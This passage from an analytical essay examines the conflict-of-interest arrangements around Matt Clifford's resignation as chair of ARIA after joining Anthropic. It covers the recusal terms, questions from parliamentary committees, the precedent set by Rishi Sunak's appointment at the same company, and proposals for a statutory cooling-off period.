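The biggest change was that the transition terms bound ARIA as well as Clifford. In August he had to leave the room when a decision might benefit Anthropic, but his colleagues could still make that decision, knowing whom their chair worked for. From September they could not agree any partnership with the company. This ban protected ARIA better than any recusal could, although it might have deprived the agency of a useful partner for two months. McDonald did not mention the existing licence, so it is unclear whether ARIA could have renewed or expanded it.

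The recusal now covered discussions and indirect benefits, so Clifford would have had to miss the board's debate about Rowan as well as the vote. But it looks narrower than the August version in one respect, because he had to withdraw only if the benefit to Anthropic was "disproportionate". If cheaper chips would help every AI developer equally, he could arguably have stayed. The word may simply have made the rule workable, since nearly all AI research benefits Anthropic a little.

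The condition about Anthropic's public positions was odd because Clifford's job was to explain those positions to governments. If Anthropic had called for a change in how Britain funds AI research, he would have had to consider whether this could seem to conflict with his duties at ARIA and, if so, raise it with officials, even though he might have helped to write the proposal.

Fortnightly reports were an improvement, because the National Audit Office had found in 2024 that few public bodies checked whether people carried out their mitigations. BIST probably received three or four reports before Clifford left. But they came from ARIA, where the chief executive answers to a board that Clifford chaired. A BIST official at the board meetings would have been a more independent check.

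It is also unclear why he had to stay. Jones reported that, according to Clifford, the Secretary of State, Jonathan Reynolds, had asked him to stay to give the government time to find a replacement. McDonald wrote that his staying would support an "orderly transition". Another board member could presumably have chaired a few meetings without these restrictions. Two months is also a short time to recruit the chair of a public body, and the government does not appear to have announced a successor or named an interim chair by early December 2026.

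### Whether anyone made him resign

Clifford presented the resignation as his own choice. He told the government that he did not want his job at Anthropic to "distract from the vital work that ARIA does". According to openDemocracy, when Darling challenged him on X, he replied that nobody had asked him to resign.

The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, which can be true even if he also left to avoid a distraction. On 4 September, two days before he decided to go, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the government that keeping both posts created "a clear conflict of interest". She did not ask him to resign in that letter, but the distraction had already started, and he could expect months of questions from her committee if he stayed.

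His decision was a reversal for Anthropic too. Less than a week earlier, the company had insisted his job would not conflict with his work at ARIA, Figueiredo (2026) reported for the regulatory news service MLex. BIST had been more careful, concluding that there was a conflict but the mitigations could deal with it. McDonald did not say the department had changed its view. If Clifford had been willing to put up with the criticism, he might still be chairing ARIA under the August terms.

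### What the committees asked

Onwurah put four questions about ARIA to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). McDonald replied because his department sponsored the agency. On 7 September Liam Byrne sent Reynolds six more questions in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). McDonald addressed his letter only to Onwurah, but it covers some of Byrne's points.

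| Question | Asked by | McDonald's answer |
|---|---|---|
| When did Clifford tell the Secretary of State about the job? | Byrne | Officials learned on 31 July; nothing about the Secretary of State |
| What was in the August arrangement? | Byrne | A two-part summary |
| How did the department assess the conflict? | Both | In line with the Code of Conduct; no criteria or reasoning |
| Did it consider how this would look to Parliament and the public? | Byrne | The assessment covered perceived conflicts; no detail |
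| What protects confidence in ARIA's independence? | Onwurah | The transition terms, set out in full |
| What stops valuable information from reaching others? | Onwurah | Duties on Clifford and ARIA, with few practical controls |
| Will the government publish the assessments, advice and mitigations? | Byrne | Only the transition terms, in the letter itself |
| Will it review the rules on moves between senior public posts and technology companies? | Byrne | Not addressed; he announced a narrower review of BIST's own processes |
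| Can a conflict be too significant to manage through recusal? | Onwurah | Not addressed |

McDonald gave the most detail about the arrangements for a chair who was already leaving, and much less about the August decision that had caused the trouble. Publishing the officials' assessment would have shown whether they had considered cases like Rowan's or only the licence. Clifford might have had a fair claim to keep his pay private, but it is hard to see a commercial reason for withholding the criteria.

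Byrne had asked for a reply by 11 September, but Reynolds does not appear to have published one. Byrne was also annoyed that BIST had not told his committee directly about the resignation, and wanted an assurance that the committee would hear about the search for a new chair.

The review McDonald announced concerns how BIST, as a new department, manages conflicts of interest. He asked officials to consider how to strengthen its processes and to work with the Cabinet Office and other public bodies. He set no deadline and did not promise to publish the results. The review could improve how BIST handles the next chair with an outside job, but it would not change the rules for advisers who have already left government.

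### When recusal is not enough

Onwurah's unanswered question was the most important one, because the government usually responds to a conflict by managing it. McDonald wrote that officials had considered whether they could mitigate the conflicts "sufficiently" for Clifford to continue. That implies they could have found mitigation insufficient, but he did not describe a case in which they would.

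Clifford's position already breached the Code of Conduct on a strict reading, because the Code rules out perceived conflicts as well as actual ones. A reasonable person could surely perceive a conflict when the chair of a public funder works full-time for a company that sells to that funder, even if he never attends a meeting about the company. BIST must have decided that good enough mitigations satisfy the Code. Departments normally read it this way, and a stricter reading would exclude many useful people from public boards.

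A more practical test is how much of the chair's job would be left after a recusal. Suppose a board meeting has twelve items, five of which concern AI, including one about Anthropic. If the chair misses only the Anthropic item, he can still do nearly all of his job, but he hears a great deal in the other four that could be useful to his employer. Missing all five would keep the information much safer, but somebody else would have to run nearly half the meeting, including everything on AI, the board's most valuable subject.

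McDonald described something close to this test when he wrote that officials had kept checking whether the August arrangements were "workable" while Clifford carried out his full responsibilities, but he did not say what they had found. ARIA's work outside AI supports the case for the arrangements, since Clifford could have chaired discussions of climate science or neurotechnology without much difficulty. But AI is now used in most sciences, so the part of ARIA's agenda that did not involve it was likely to shrink.

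Recusal also works better for occasional conflicts. A board member whose sister runs a laboratory can leave the room when the laboratory applies for a grant, and the rest of her work is unaffected. Clifford would have spent every working day at Anthropic and would have had to keep what he knew from ARIA out of his advice to colleagues there. Even a scrupulous person may find that difficult, because it can be hard to remember where an idea came from.

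BIST could reasonably have decided in August that this was too much. Its officials may have had good arguments against that decision, such as a shortage of candidates or unfinished work at ARIA, but McDonald gave none.

### What still bound a former adviser

Clifford's former job in Downing Street put almost no limits on his work at Anthropic. His ten-week restriction on investment work had expired in October 2025, and the Business Appointment Rules probably did not cover him. He still had a duty of confidentiality, but he did not need anyone's permission to take the job.

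Officials therefore had a clear reason to examine the move only because he chaired ARIA. The Code of Conduct required him to tell the department before taking another job. If he had left ARIA when his first term ended and joined Anthropic the next day, BIST might have had nothing to assess. The public would have learned about the job from the announcement, and the government would have had no obvious power to set conditions on it.

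The transition terms did not fill this gap. They lasted only while he was chair, apart from any continuing duty of confidentiality. None of the terms McDonald described prevented Clifford from lobbying British ministers for Anthropic, during the two months or afterwards, as long as he did not use his position at ARIA to do it. Anthropic may have asked a colleague to handle its dealings with Britain, but BIST did not publicly require this.

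### The advice on Rishi Sunak's job at Anthropic

A year earlier, the former prime minister Rishi Sunak had joined Anthropic under much tighter published conditions. As a former minister, he had to apply to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which advised on such jobs at the time and explained its reasoning in *Business Appointment Application* (2025). Sunak was to be a part-time senior adviser on economic and geopolitical trends. He said his pay would go to a charity he had founded with his wife, and that he would have no contact with the British government.

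The Committee first considered whether the job could look like a reward for something Sunak had done in office. He had started the AI Safety Institute and led the 2023 summit, but the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic. He had never met the company one-to-one, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a round table with him in May 2023. The Committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward.

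The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments was also fairly relaxed about what Sunak knew, because fourteen months had passed since he left office, the government had changed and AI had moved on. It was stricter about whom he could influence, and thought that if he initiated any contact with the government for Anthropic, it would be "impossible to mitigate the risk of perceived lobbying". The committee considered some risks too large to manage, so Sunak had to avoid such contact altogether. This was the closest thing to an answer to Onwurah's question that any official body had published about Anthropic.

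The Committee set five conditions. It barred Sunak indefinitely from using privileged information from his time in office. For two years from his last day as a minister, he also could not lobby the government or its arm's-length bodies, advise Anthropic on bids or contracts with them, or initiate any engagement with them on the company's behalf. His role was limited to strategic, economic and geopolitical advice that did not conflict with his time as Prime Minister. Anthropic confirmed in writing that it would comply and that other staff would deal with the British government. The two-year limits expired in July 2026, shortly before Clifford joined.

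When Clifford joined Anthropic, he had been out of Downing Street for almost as long as Sunak had been when he took his own job. Sunak had been far more powerful, with access to sensitive information on nearly every subject and the authority to make decisions. Clifford had only advised, mostly on AI, but his move carried more risk in other respects.

His information was probably more current, because Labour was still in office and carrying out much of the plan he had written. The government had also made two agreements with Anthropic while he was AI Opportunities Adviser. In February 2025, a month after he took the post, DSIT signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding with the company, covering the use of Claude in public services and support for British start-ups. In July 2025, his last month in the post, DSIT launched a research partnership on AI safeguards that included Anthropic.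 The Cabinet Office had noted that both agreements came after Sunak left office.

There is no evidence that Clifford negotiated either agreement or that the job was connected to them. But the Committee would have asked about both, and the answer would have been public. If Clifford's remit included Britain, the Committee would also have had to consider that his new job consisted of the activity Sunak had promised to avoid.

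Clifford could probably still have joined Anthropic on the same terms as Sunak. He could have met ministers in Paris or Tokyo immediately, but could not have initiated contact with the British government on the company's behalf until the end of July 2027. That would have been a modest inconvenience for an employer with 70 policy staff.

### The case for a statutory cooling-off period

Darling argued in openDemocracy for a firmer rule, a statutory cooling-off period for anyone who moves from making policy to a company that the policy was meant to regulate. He wrote that British start-ups would now compete for public contracts against a lobbyist who had the phone number of every politician and official who mattered. Clifford had got that access, he added, because he was supposed to be the start-ups' champion.

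Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, was more worried about knowledge than contacts. He argued that if somebody takes a detailed understanding of AI policy to a private company soon after leaving government, the state may be in a weaker position to argue for caution later. Anthropic would know, for example, which objections had divided ministers and which rules officials thought they could not enforce. Confidentiality covers the documents, but a former adviser cannot help using much of the judgement gained in the job.

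Clifford's move was also one of several from government to technology companies. Sunak advises Microsoft as well as Anthropic, and the former chancellor George Osborne works for OpenAI. Sunak's former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, runs external affairs at Anthropic, according to City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll*. Advisers who expect such jobs may avoid upsetting likely employers while still in government. A cooling-off period would weaken that temptation but not remove it. Beeban Kidron, who had opposed the government on copyright, welcomed Clifford's resignation from ARIA and wanted a clear line between the interests of technology companies and those of citizens.

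Some people in British technology welcomed the news. Dom Hallas, who runs the Startup Coalition, publicly congratulated Clifford and called it "very exciting stuff". Hallas spoke for some of the companies that Darling thought would suffer. Darling attributed such reactions partly to Clifford's expected influence as a funder through ARIA. That explanation is possible but hard to show.

The main difficulty is deciding how long the ban should last, which Darling did not specify. Clifford left Downing Street at the end of July 2025, so a one-year ban would have expired at about the time officials heard of his plans and would not have delayed his start at Anthropic. A two-year ban would have stopped him, but that is a long restriction for someone who gave about six months of unpaid advice, and ministers would have struggled to recruit anyone who still had a career in the industry. It would also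 have kept him from work that posed little risk to the British government, such as talking to other countries about AI safety.

Limits on contact, like Sunak's, seem a better fit for short-term advisers. They address Darling's worry about phone numbers and let the adviser earn a living. They do less about Brake's concern, because an adviser can explain how officials in Whitehall think without calling any of them. A short ban on joining companies the adviser had dealt with directly, followed by a longer ban on lobbying, would address both concerns more fully. Parliament would also have to decide how to enforce these bans.

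To settle the dispute over ARIA, BIST needed only to decide in August that Clifford must choose between his jobs at ARIA and Anthropic. A cooling-off period would not have settled it, because such a period starts when somebody leaves a post, and Clifford wanted to keep his.
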